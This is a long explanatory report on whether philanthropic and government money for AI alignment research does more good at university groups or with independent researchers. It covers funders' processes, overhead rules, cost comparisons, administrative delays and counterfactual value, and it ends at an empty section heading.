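# Funding University Groups or Independent Researchers for AI Alignment Work

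## The funders, the recipients and the disagreement

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers and users intend. AI companies fund a good deal of it in-house. Much of the rest has depended on a handful of philanthropic funders, who have given money to university professors, charities and people working alone. Grantmakers and recipients have long disagreed about whether a grant achieves more inside a university or outside one. The main funders have paid for both, so the disagreement is mostly about where additional money should go.

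### Who the recipients are

A university group is a professor with students and staff, whom a university employs and administers. An independent researcher has no employer and lives on a grant. A nonprofit research organisation is a charity that employs researchers and is not part of a university. One example is FAR.AI, which reported over $30 million of commitments from several funders for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Grants often reach researchers through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers a grant for a person or project without charitable status.

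Real grants fit these definitions badly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly directs the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publishes a list of its grants going back to 2019, and many of them are hard to classify. In 2024 Haydn Belfield received $16,000 in his own name to top up a scholarship, so someone studying at a university can hold the kind of personal grant that usually supports an independent researcher. The Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago received $380,000 through the university in 2023 and $329,000 through a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), in 2026. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague receives its SFF money through another charity, Epistea. People also move between the categories. Andrew Critch, who helped set up SFF, has been a research fellow at a nonprofit, the Machine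 Intelligence Research Institute, and a research scientist at UC Berkeley, where SFF supported his work with $898,000 in 2021.

The number of "university grants" depends on whether one counts by recipient or by where the work was done, and the two counts can differ by a factor of three.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder. Its main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but its own staff choose the grants. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, with August alone accounting for $352 million.

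Coefficient Giving does not break those totals down into universities and other recipients, but it has funded both. In 2021, for instance, it gave about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 research areas, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest and could ask for computing costs, for salaries on a single project lasting six months to two years, or for general support of an existing nonprofit. New professors, and people still looking for a faculty job, could also ask for a start-up package for an academic lab. Founders could ask for seed money for a new research organisation outside the universities, but Open Philanthropy warned them to expect more due diligence and a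 higher bar.

That warning is one of the few times a funder has put such a preference in writing, but it is narrow. It did not apply to existing nonprofits and seems to have been about starting a new institution, which a new professor does not have to do.

Eighteen months later, the emphasis had shifted. Coefficient Giving now sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and in 2026 it started Project Tailwind to find founders for them. The grants it highlighted were more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit, $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. None of these is a professor's lab, but that need not reflect a policy about universities, since few professors'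 labs could spend $70 million in two years.

The largest grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that was about a month old when the grant became public in July 2026, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with $52 million more depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The base includes a small budget for regranting, some of it for alignment research elsewhere. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation. Resolution plans to use AI systems to automate part of alignment theory, and it justifies the scale by the need for speed. It expects good research to continue in academia and small nonprofits, but says existing work happens "at academic speed or in small nonprofits" while AI developers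 move much faster.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-Process

SFF has no programme staff with settled views about who deserves money. It recruits a fresh panel of outside evaluators, called recommenders, for each round, and combines their judgements by a procedure called the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation"). Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main parts. In outline it goes like this:

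1. An applicant files a form, which doubles as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick advance that one of a set of trusted individuals can approve. Applications that get no advance rarely reach the panel.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application they want to fund. The curve gives the value of the first dollar, the amount at which one more dollar would be worth nothing, and the path between.
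3. The recommenders argue with each other and revise their curves.
4. The funder draws the same sort of curve for each recommender, to express how far he wants to defer to that person.
5. Software then hands out the budget in small slices. Each slice goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that moment, who passes it to the application highest on his or her own curves. The values fall as the money accumulates, and the next slice follows.
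6. The funder looks at the result and can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender values the next dollar at 10 − x/20,000 if it goes to a university lab and 5 − y/20,000 if it goes to an independent researcher, where x and y are the dollars each has received so far. The recommender gives everything to the lab until x reaches $100,000, when the lab's next dollar is worth 5, the same as the independent's first. After that, the recommender splits the money equally between them. With $160,000 to give, the lab gets $130,000 and the independent gets $30,000. If another recommender had already given the lab $100,000, this one would have split the money equally from the start.

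Recommenders in this system don't vote, so one enthusiast whom the funder trusts enough can get an application funded even if everyone else ignored it. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million, about $9.7 million of it as pledges to match outside donations, on the advice of twelve recommenders. Six sat on a main panel, three on a panel concerned with freedom and three on one concerned with fairness. Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University, for example, received $170,000, all of it from the fairness panel. The main panel directed about $48,000 of its $14.97 million to universities, or 0.3%, while the fairness panel directed $341,000 of its $1.8 million to them, or 19%. The university labs that applied may simply have suited the fairness panel's brief, but a professor's chances still seem to have depended heavily on who read the application.

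Adding up the grants that SFF paid directly to universities or to their fundraising foundations, including matching pledges, gives the following for five of its rounds:

| Round | Total | Paid directly to universities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | $9.8M | $2.05M | 21% |
| Second half of 2021 | $9.6M | $0 | 0% |
| 2024 | $19.9M | $1.68M | 8% |
| 2025 | $34.3M | $0.58M | 1.7% |
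| 2026 | $63.6M | $1.05M | 1.7% |

These figures cover everything SFF supports, including biosecurity, longevity and journalism, and some of the university money has nothing to do with alignment. They also exclude grants that reach university groups through a charity. In the second half of 2021, when universities got nothing directly, BERI received $498,000 for its collaboration with CHAI. Including the Chicago laboratory, the Prague group and BERI's work with a Berkeley cybersecurity centre would raise the 2026 figure to about $3 million, still under 5% of the round. In 2025, three named researchers whose grants were not tied to a university post (John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor) received $690,000 between them through fiscal sponsors, more than all the universities together.

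The list leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so the low share also doesn't show that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) turns universities away. SFF's rules are, if anything, easier on universities. A university can submit several applications in one round, as long as each comes from a distinct lab or project, while an independent researcher must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying.

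The 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, compared with the $14 million to $28 million SFF had expected, partly because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that recommenders faced over 200 applications with 30 hours nominally set aside to review them, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spent longer than that and already knew many of the applicants, but applicants the recommenders don't know have to make their case very quickly.

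### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

For years, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of EA Funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, handled small grants to individuals, who could apply directly. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, and EA Funds puts the total at just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, less than the smallest grant that Open Philanthropy normally offered in its 2025 call. Most of the people who chose the grants did so part-time and spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations. EA Funds does not report how the total was divided between university and other recipients.

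LTFF closed in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its outgoing head explained that few others made AI safety grants in 2017, but several grantmakers now do so on a large scale. The outgoing head added that the fund's managers had other work they considered more valuable. Governments now fund alignment work too. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has announced its first 60 grants and total funding of £27 million.

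The third reason matters most for this dispute. Many of the grants that most excited the outgoing head, including grants to individuals, were legally complicated for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the host charity. These grants took up disproportionate time, and the head had begun to shape decisions around what the charity could comfortably handle. Even a small grant to an independent researcher may therefore take a lot of the funder's time to administer.

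About $0.9 million, a quarter of LTFF's remaining money, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds runs with a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project may all apply. Grants will usually be under $150,000, and EA Funds expects few above $300,000. The seed money would cover about six grants of $150,000, so the fund has to raise more before it can match its predecessor. EA Funds argues that the field is short of organisations, that plenty of programmes already train people, and that applicants who cannot get money in time may settle for a safer option such as a PhD.

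Most of the other three-quarters, about $2.8 million, was to go out through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka introduced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). It opens a version of the S-Process to any large donor. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. Habryka expected the first round to total $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others matched it. Recommendations were due around October 23, 2026, with a new round expected every three months. Universities, companies and individuals can apply. Unlike SFF, the platform does not require individuals to already have a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone sponsors them itself if their work counts as charitable.

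### What the disagreement is about

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes once split an argument for favouring academia into separate claims. One was that people in universities should be doing a lot of good safety work, which Byrnes thought hardly anyone would dispute. Another was that funders should stop paying independents and nonprofits because universities do the work better. Byrnes rejected this claim, arguing that only some projects suit a university and that some capable people lack the credentials to get in. His opponent did not believe it either. He wanted the field to promote academic careers over independent research, and did not think money was the issue. The two agreed to judge case by case.

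Byrnes also distinguished between funding a particular professor's project and endowing a chair in AI safety. A grant for a particular project can compete on its merits with any project outside academia. He considered an endowed chair a worse bet, since the university may well spend the money on whatever its professors were going to do anyway.

None of the funders described here has said that it wants to stop funding universities or independent researchers. But somebody has to read each application, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. A funder with plenty of money and few evaluators will tend to make large grants to organisations that can spend them. The Resolution grant alone is about four and a half times what LTFF gave away in its whole existence, over 820 grants. EA Funds responds that large grants depend on earlier small ones, since somebody had to support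 today's big organisations when they were two people with an idea. On that view, a professor with one student and an independent researcher are competing less with each other than with the $100 million nonprofit.

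## Working out what a grant costs: overhead, pay and delay

US universities charge the federal government a lot for overhead, the part of a grant that covers a university's general running costs, but some of the main private funders of alignment research pay far less. People who prefer to fund independent researchers often point to overhead, but for these private funders, salaries, tuition and delay can matter more.

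### How overhead works

Direct costs, such as a researcher's salary, computing or travel, belong to one project. Indirect costs, or overhead, include buildings, libraries and payroll staff, which nobody can assign to a single project. A university adds overhead to a grant as a percentage of direct costs.

Each US university negotiates its own overhead rate for federal grants by submitting a proposal with audited accounts to the Department of Health and Human Services or the Department of Defense. The agreed rate usually lasts two to four years. Most rates fall between 30% and 70%, with a median of about 56% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026).

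The overhead rate applies only to modified total direct costs, which include salaries, benefits, supplies, travel and the first $50,000 of any subaward (money passed on to another institution). They exclude equipment, rent, scholarships, the rest of each subaward, and tuition remission (a student's tuition charged to the grant). Overhead is therefore a smaller share of all direct costs than the headline rate. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid overhead of 38% to 40% of all direct costs for forty years, while the median negotiated rate rose from 43% to 56%.

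Private funders set their own terms. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* lets a university charge at most 10% of total direct costs for overhead, and nothing on money it passes to subgrantees. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* sets the same 10% limit on grants for research on cooperation involving AI systems.

Take a project with direct costs of $100,000 and a university with a negotiated rate of 55%, close to the median:

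| Overhead rule | Overhead | Total grant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all direct costs | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| 55%, with every cost in the base | $55,000 | $155,000 |
| 55%, with $40,000 of tuition and equipment outside the base | $33,000 | $133,000 |

A 55% overhead rate charged on every direct cost takes 35% of the total grant. In that case the two funders' bills differ by $45,000, but the difference falls to $23,000 if the project spends heavily on tuition and equipment. A server the lab buys may count as equipment and be exempt from federal overhead. Rented cloud computing probably isn't exempt, because Attain Partners' *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026) includes services in the costs on which overhead is charged.

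### Who pays the difference

The university covers most of the $45,000, but the funder may have to pay some of it. Harvard FAS's *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs*, a pilot that began in November 2025, requires foundation grants to bring in at least 15% on everything except capital equipment. That is $15,000 on the $100,000 project, $5,000 more than Coefficient Giving allows.

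The professor has to find the $5,000 before Harvard will accept the grant. The professor can charge the grant for part of their own academic-year salary, which Harvard would otherwise have paid. If the funder allows it, the grant can also cover rent and administrative salaries. The professor can also use discretionary money or, as a last resort, ask for a waiver. If $5,000 of existing salary goes into a budget that stays at $110,000, only $95,000 is left for additional research, so the funder has in effect paid the extra overhead.

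That leaves $40,000 for the university to cover. Harvard would have to cover more, because its full overhead rate, which it expects companies and foreign governments to pay, is 68.5%.

Harvard accepts the funder's own rate, even below the 15% minimum, on student fellowships, on equipment grants, and on awards reserved for early-career researchers if the professor is untenured and within ten years of a PhD. A professor's project grant does not count as a fellowship just because it pays a student. A funder who mainly wants to support a student may therefore do better with a fellowship through the university than with a grant to the supervisor. Calling the money a gift doesn't avoid the charge, since Harvard also takes 15% of spending from gifts, except for direct student support.

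It is harder to say whether the university loses $40,000. A negotiated rate reflects average costs, and one more student in an existing office adds less than the average, at least until the lab needs more space. Universities can reply that they already subsidise research. They recovered about 71% of their indirect research costs between 2010 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Attain Partners put the shortfall at $6.8 billion in the 2023 fiscal year. Two university associations commissioned the Attain study, and universities reported the shortfall figure.

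High overhead is a poor reason for a funder with a 10% cap to avoid universities. About 9% of the funder's money goes to overhead, and the university supplies premises and services that an independent researcher would have to buy. Overhead is a stronger objection for a donor who pays the full rate. It also matters to anyone who counts the university's $40,000 as a cost to society, because that money could have paid for teaching or other research. A funder who thinks alignment research is a better use of the $40,000 might instead see it as a contribution from the university.

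### The attempted federal cap

In 2025 the US government tried to bring the overhead rates it pays universities closer to those foundations pay. In February, NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead for new and existing grants, arguing that "universities readily accept grants from these foundations". The Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Defense had also announced 15% caps by mid-May.

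NIH's comparison leaves out who pays the overhead that foundations don't cover. The federal government funded 55% of university research spending in the 2024 fiscal year. A university can afford a few foundation grants at 10% overhead partly because the government, its largest funder, pays a much higher rate.

Courts blocked the caps, and Congress then wrote the existing system into several funding laws for 2026. NSF had meanwhile put a clause in new awards that would have applied the cap to the whole award if a later court ruling allowed it. NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) withdrew the cap, effective September 1, 2026, and removed that clause from awards made since May 2025. The Defense Department lost in court and dropped its appeal. In August 2026 a judge ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 of a university association's legal fees (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university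 group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research*).

The White House has since tried a less direct approach. *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would leave negotiated rates alone but tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower rates, all else being equal. Political appointees would make those decisions. A stopgap funding law blocks the rule through December 11, 2026, according to *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026). Senator Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, supports continuing the block, according to *Collins Supports Blocking OMB Grant Rule, Even if Not in Bills* (Quinn, 2026).

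The caps covered only federal awards, so none of this changes what a private funder pays today. But a fall in the federal rate from 55% to 15% would have cost a university $40,000 on every $100,000 of eligible direct costs. The university would then have had good reason to turn down private grants that pay 10% overhead, or to include more of its running costs in those grants' budgets. Some of that risk remains, because a bill before Congress, the Federal Grant Accountability Act, would limit federal overhead to the average that private funders allow. Every foundation with a low cap would then help lower the federal rate.

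### A year of one person's work

Salaries make up most of a small research grant. The table below compares the cost of funding a doctoral student, a postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a PhD) and an independent researcher for a year in the United States. Pay, tuition and the other direct costs are round assumptions, not published averages, and a grantmaker should replace them with the applicant's own figures. The table assumes the same pay for the postdoc and the independent researcher, so the difference in their cost comes from whether they work at a university or independently.

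| | Doctoral student | Postdoc | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend or salary (assumed) | $50,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Employer's taxes, insurance and benefits (assumed) | $5,000 | $18,750 | $18,750 |
| Tuition charged to the grant (assumed) | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Computing (assumed) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Office (assumed) | in overhead | in overhead | $6,000 |
| Direct costs | $90,000 | $103,750 | $109,750 |
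| University overhead at 10%, or fiscal sponsor's fee at 10% | $9,000 | $10,375 | $12,194 |
| **Cost to the funder** | **$99,000** | **$114,125** | **$121,944** |

The independent researcher's last cost is a fiscal sponsor's fee. Ashgro, a sponsor that specialises in AI safety, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's total revenue, according to its *FAQs*. A 10% fee on revenue is 11% of direct costs, slightly more than Coefficient Giving allows a university. The independent researcher would cost about $115,500 with a 5% fee, and about $118,000 with the 7% fee that *Announcing SparkWell* gives for another sponsor. These fees cover accounting, legal work and tax compliance, and the table assumes that office space is extra.

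On these assumptions, a postdoc and an independent researcher cost nearly the same if the funder caps overhead at 10%. If the funder pays 55% overhead, the postdoc costs about $161,000 a year, and the independent researcher is much cheaper.

The doctoral student's place in the ranking depends on tuition. A year costs $71,500 if the university charges no tuition to the grant and $137,500 if it charges $60,000. The student may also spend part of the year on courses rather than research.

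Pay matters even more. An independent researcher paid $120,000 would cost about $184,000, which changes the cost far more than any plausible difference in sponsors' fees would. A project that needs $500,000 of computing would cost about the same in all three settings.

Published grants give only a rough check on these figures. The Cooperative AI Foundation allows up to £100,000 for a one-person early-career project lasting up to 12 months. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $42,000 would fund the independent researcher in the table for roughly four months, so many of its grantees presumably worked for short periods or on much lower pay.

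A $75,000 grant to a self-employed researcher is worth a good deal less than a $75,000 salary. Under Ashgro's usual arrangement, the researcher becomes its employee and pays ordinary income tax. Someone who takes a grant as a self-employed person may avoid Ashgro's fee, but in the United States generally owes both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll tax, and also has to arrange health insurance.

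### Delay inside a university

A university group may have money it cannot spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it grew to about 40 staff who worked on AI safety, biological risks and other long-range questions. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a long-time researcher's account of how the institute ended.

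According to Sandberg, after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get the money into an account they could spend from. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Much of it went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

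The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became a separate organisation. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

This account comes mainly from the institute's side. Sandberg warned that his report would be neither unbiased nor complete, and it has little on the faculty's reasons. The Future of Humanity Institute also referred to "administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. The Decoder blamed bureaucratic hurdles in *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, but cited Sandberg's report as its source.

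FHI was also unusual because it was a large interdisciplinary institute inside a philosophy faculty. Its case is a better warning about large grants that depend on rapid hiring than about a computer science professor adding one doctoral student, which departments handle every year. Before making a large grant of this kind, a funder could ask who will process the appointments and whether the department has frozen any.

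A charity can do some of this work for the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has worked with university groups since 2017. It buys equipment, software and food for them, pays for travel and hires outside experts. In a call for new collaborators, BERI offered these services free to the groups it selected, and said it had provided more than $6 million of support at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. Donors cover the cost. When Open Philanthropy funded BERI's work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2017, it explained that universities often struggle to spend money flexibly on support services. Open Philanthropy reports that it later gave $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 cohort.

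In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people it had helped, and 28 answered. On average, they reported that 35% of the projects would not have happened without BERI, and that another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their own effort. The true figures are probably lower, because BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently and they were judging a free service. Even so, the answers suggest that university administration was a real obstacle for these groups.

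BERI was still operating in April 2026, when it advertised a job paying $110,000 to $150,000 a year for someone to take on senior responsibilities and eventually run the organization. It was also looking for a part-time assistant for a robotics safety lab at Princeton.

A funder can split a grant between the university and BERI. In the $100,000 example, it might send $70,000 to the university for salaries and $30,000 to BERI for computing and contractors. The university would normally charge overhead only on the $70,000, though the funder may have to help cover BERI's own costs.

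### Paying people outside universities

Independent researchers don't have to go through a faculty office, but funders can find it harder to pay them. According to Ashgro, some foundations give only to public charities. Setting up a charity for one person's project is slow and expensive, so many independent researchers need a fiscal sponsor. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts applicants without an affiliation but warns that their applications may take longer.

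The legal difficulties that LTFF's outgoing head described in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* affected grants to companies and to work close to policy advocacy as well as grants to individuals, but most of LTFF's grants had no such problems. The head thought the host charity's caution was reasonable and understood that it was working on better procedures for LTFF's successor. Some of the delay may therefore come from a particular charity's procedures, which it can improve.

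Waiting is also riskier for people without an employer, since a professor whose grant is late still draws a salary. AI Safety Support, a small charity that helped people enter the field, ran out of money while it waited for LTFF to decide on its application. The delay was not the only reason the work ended, because the charity's head was burnt out by then and would not have continued for another funding period even with the grant.

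A few days after announcing the end of the project, the head of AI Safety Support learned that LTFF was short of money and that the application had met LTFF's usual standard. In the meantime, a private donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, assuming that LTFF had plenty of money and that its silence meant it had found a problem. The head later said that better communication would have been an easier improvement than faster decisions. If LTFF had explained that it was short of money, the head could have told the donor.

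## Judging which research would not happen without the grant

A cheap grant is still poor value if someone else would have funded the work, or if the researcher spends it on a problem that matters little. Universities and private grantmakers each push researchers towards certain problems, which gives a funder some idea of which work would not happen without its grant.

### What each setting rewards

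*The role of academia in AI Safety*, the 2022 post that Byrnes was answering, argued for publishing. It said that alignment researchers had plenty of high-level ideas but too few concrete problems, and that writing papers would force them to solve something definite. Well-defined problems might also attract excellent researchers who cared about the subject but found it too vague to work on.

One commenter replied that the need to publish leads people to the wrong problems. The commenter expected academics to study current machine learning systems, because longer-term questions are too uncertain, and to choose pieces of the problem they could solve quickly. The author accepted that some of this would happen but preferred it to being "unable to measure much progress". Another commenter doubted that anyone could yet divide alignment into useful pieces, since doing so might amount to solving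 the hardest part.

According to a comment on Leon Lang's *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), papers in the main AI conferences and journals have to show that something works or offer a theory that explains a known phenomenon. The commenter wrote that pure theory about catastrophic risk is harder to publish, and could not imagine a student publishing enough of it for a dissertation. The pressure to meet these standards is probably strongest on doctoral students and untenured professors. A tenured professor can go a few years without a prestigious paper, although the professor's students usually can't.

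Independent researchers can ignore conferences, but they have to convince one of a few grantmakers, and do it again when the money runs out. In 2026 Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (explaining what happens inside an AI model), complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Braun's examples of ambitious work included deep learning theory and agent foundations (the study of what it means for an agent to reason and choose well). Proposals for such work rarely have good short-term milestones, and the applicants often lack an obvious track record.

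Braun later qualified the complaint, saying that all the directions on the list had some funding, that Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying to overcome the problem, and that grantmakers might not be able to fix it easily. Others in the discussion thought that funding was not biased against ambition, or that a higher bar for ambitious work was reasonable. It is hard to tell a slow success from a failure after one year. But Braun also believed that top interpretability researchers could review far more funding proposals than they receive, and a funder could send them more quite cheaply.

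Some critics think the whole field has drifted towards easy problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* calls this "streetlighting", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. The essay assumes this claim and does not try to prove it. If the claim is right, moving money from professors to independent researchers won't help much.

### How much relevant work academics already do

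Safety funders have often justified their spending by pointing out how few people work on the problem. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that the funders were not counting academics whose work helps with AI safety but isn't labeled as such.

Leech started with a rough estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied it by the share of their work that might help align very advanced systems:

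relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI work meant to make systems more capable, and S is the share meant to make current systems safe. CS is the part of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech assumed that this adjacent work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem.

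The model leaves out industry and every other academic field. It also counts CHAI, FHI and similar university groups as part of the dedicated safety community, to avoid double counting. Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated community's. Leech was confident that the contribution was notable but not confident about its size, and warned that "the output means are not to be trusted".

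An example with made-up percentages shows why. Take 90,000 academics, with C at 80%, S at 5% and CS at 5%:

| SL (assumed) | Relevant academics | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 162 |
| 1% | 81 | 16 |

Leech knew of 37 people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and worked on the subject full-time. The academics contribute more than four times as much as those 37 people in the first row and less than half as much in the second. SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so the answer is proportional to it, and people disagree about SL more than any other number. Leech acknowledged that academic work would have almost no relevance if short-term and long-term safety are really separate problems.

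Buck Shlegeris, now chief executive of Redwood Research, gave the estimate a weight of about 30%. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would contribute little to its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the first row of the table, counting only the 37, that share would make 810 academics worth about 16 specialists, a discount of 98%. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and Shlegeris named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed to him more significant.

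Leech replied that weighting by value was clearly better but that headcount was easier to get. Leech had happened to come across the nine contributions, and there were probably many more. Another commenter thought the argument proved too much, since nobody would call animal welfare well covered just because many academics study animals.

Even a perfect version of the model would not be enough to decide which grants to make, because it estimates a total, and a grant only changes that total at the margin. Many people in a field of 90,000 might redirect their work if they received a grant. A professor who already has a salary and a laboratory may take up alignment for the cost of funding one student, which is excellent value unless the professor would have done so anyway.

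### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a grant is what it adds beyond what would have happened without it. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two $100,000 projects. The professor's project is worth 10 units and has an 80% chance of getting money elsewhere, while the independent researcher's is worth 5 and has a 10% chance. Funding the professor adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 units on average. Funding the independent researcher adds 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so the funder should choose that project even though it is worth half as much.

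This leaves out what the other funder does with the money it saves. If that money goes to something worth v units to alignment, the grant to the professor adds 2 + 0.8v and the grant to the independent adds 4.5 + 0.1v. The professor's grant adds more once v exceeds about 3.6. If the other funder is a general science agency that would spend the money on unrelated computer science, v is close to zero and the independent's grant still adds more. But a dedicated alignment fund with other good proposals waiting might easily have a next-best project worth 4 or 5.

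A grant's effect also depends on what the researcher would do without it. Braun guessed that Steven Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much by joining an AI company and doing less ambitious safety work. The effect of funding Byrnes is therefore the difference between his own research and whatever he would do at the company.

The Challenge Fund described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to say that their research qualifies, so it is more useful for funders to ask where else applicants have applied, whether they were funded, and what they will do if this application is rejected.

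### Who else would pay

Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, expected public concern about AI to bring more money and people to academic safety research, and expected academia to grow faster than independent research or nonprofits. Lang admitted that the evidence was thin. One Amsterdam faculty member was planning a course and four others were looking into the subject.

One commenter thought philanthropists should usually refuse projects that were likely to get an academic grant, and look for work that mainstream academics consider uncool. Another wanted academics to try traditional funders first, because independent researchers have fewer funders to apply to, and suggested employing someone to help the academics apply.

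Academic interest in AI safety has grown. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. But academia's share of the field may not have grown, since the nonprofits have grown too.

Interest in AI alignment has come with new funding. By mid-2025 Schmidt Sciences had awarded more than $10 million to 27 AI safety research projects. The UK-led Alignment Project started that July with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. That $12 million covers a much narrower category than the $168 million in Coefficient Giving's own figures.

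The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 of them from a budget that grew to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, so an ordinary academic could not have counted on the money. But about 59% of shortlisted applicants succeeded, and they are closer to the people a philanthropist would want to fund. The 41 shortlisted proposals it did not fund would be a good place for a private funder to look.

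The announcement does not give the number of the 60 grants that went to universities. It describes three grants, two to university teams and one to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Most of the other winners that are easy to find work at universities or research institutes, but they may be easier to find because those places have press offices, which independent researchers lack.

The Alignment Project's rules were easier for applicants with employers. A lead applicant needed an employment contract for the length of the grant, which ruled out most doctoral students, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Independent researchers were welcome to apply, and the organisers would usually pair them with an organisation to receive the money. The project normally paid monthly in arrears, so that organisation might have to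 pay the researcher's salary before being reimbursed. The organisers had no preference between teams and individuals, but the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed the team's track record among its criteria.

Professors cannot rely on this funding every year. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

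Little funding is reserved for independent researchers. The Transformative AI Fund started small, and Lightcone Commons is also open to universities. A professor can apply to most of the funders open to independents, as well as to government agencies. The commenters were therefore right that, on average, a professor is more likely to get the money from another funder.

Some cases don't fit the average. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* reported that Ben Van Roy, a Stanford professor, won an Alignment Project grant for a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. This is close to the kind of theory that Lang's commenter expected academic funders to neglect. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* deliberately favoured areas that its organisers thought the safety community underrated, so public money can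 sometimes be the less conventional choice.

Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, shares another of the grants. Open Philanthropy had earlier included Ganguli in a $15.7 million set of alignment grants for projects led mostly by academics. Perhaps Ganguli could have found other money all along, or perhaps the philanthropic grant helped draw Ganguli into the field and the public grant followed. In the second case, the philanthropic grant was worth far more than the simple calculation suggests.

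### The cost of working apart from academia

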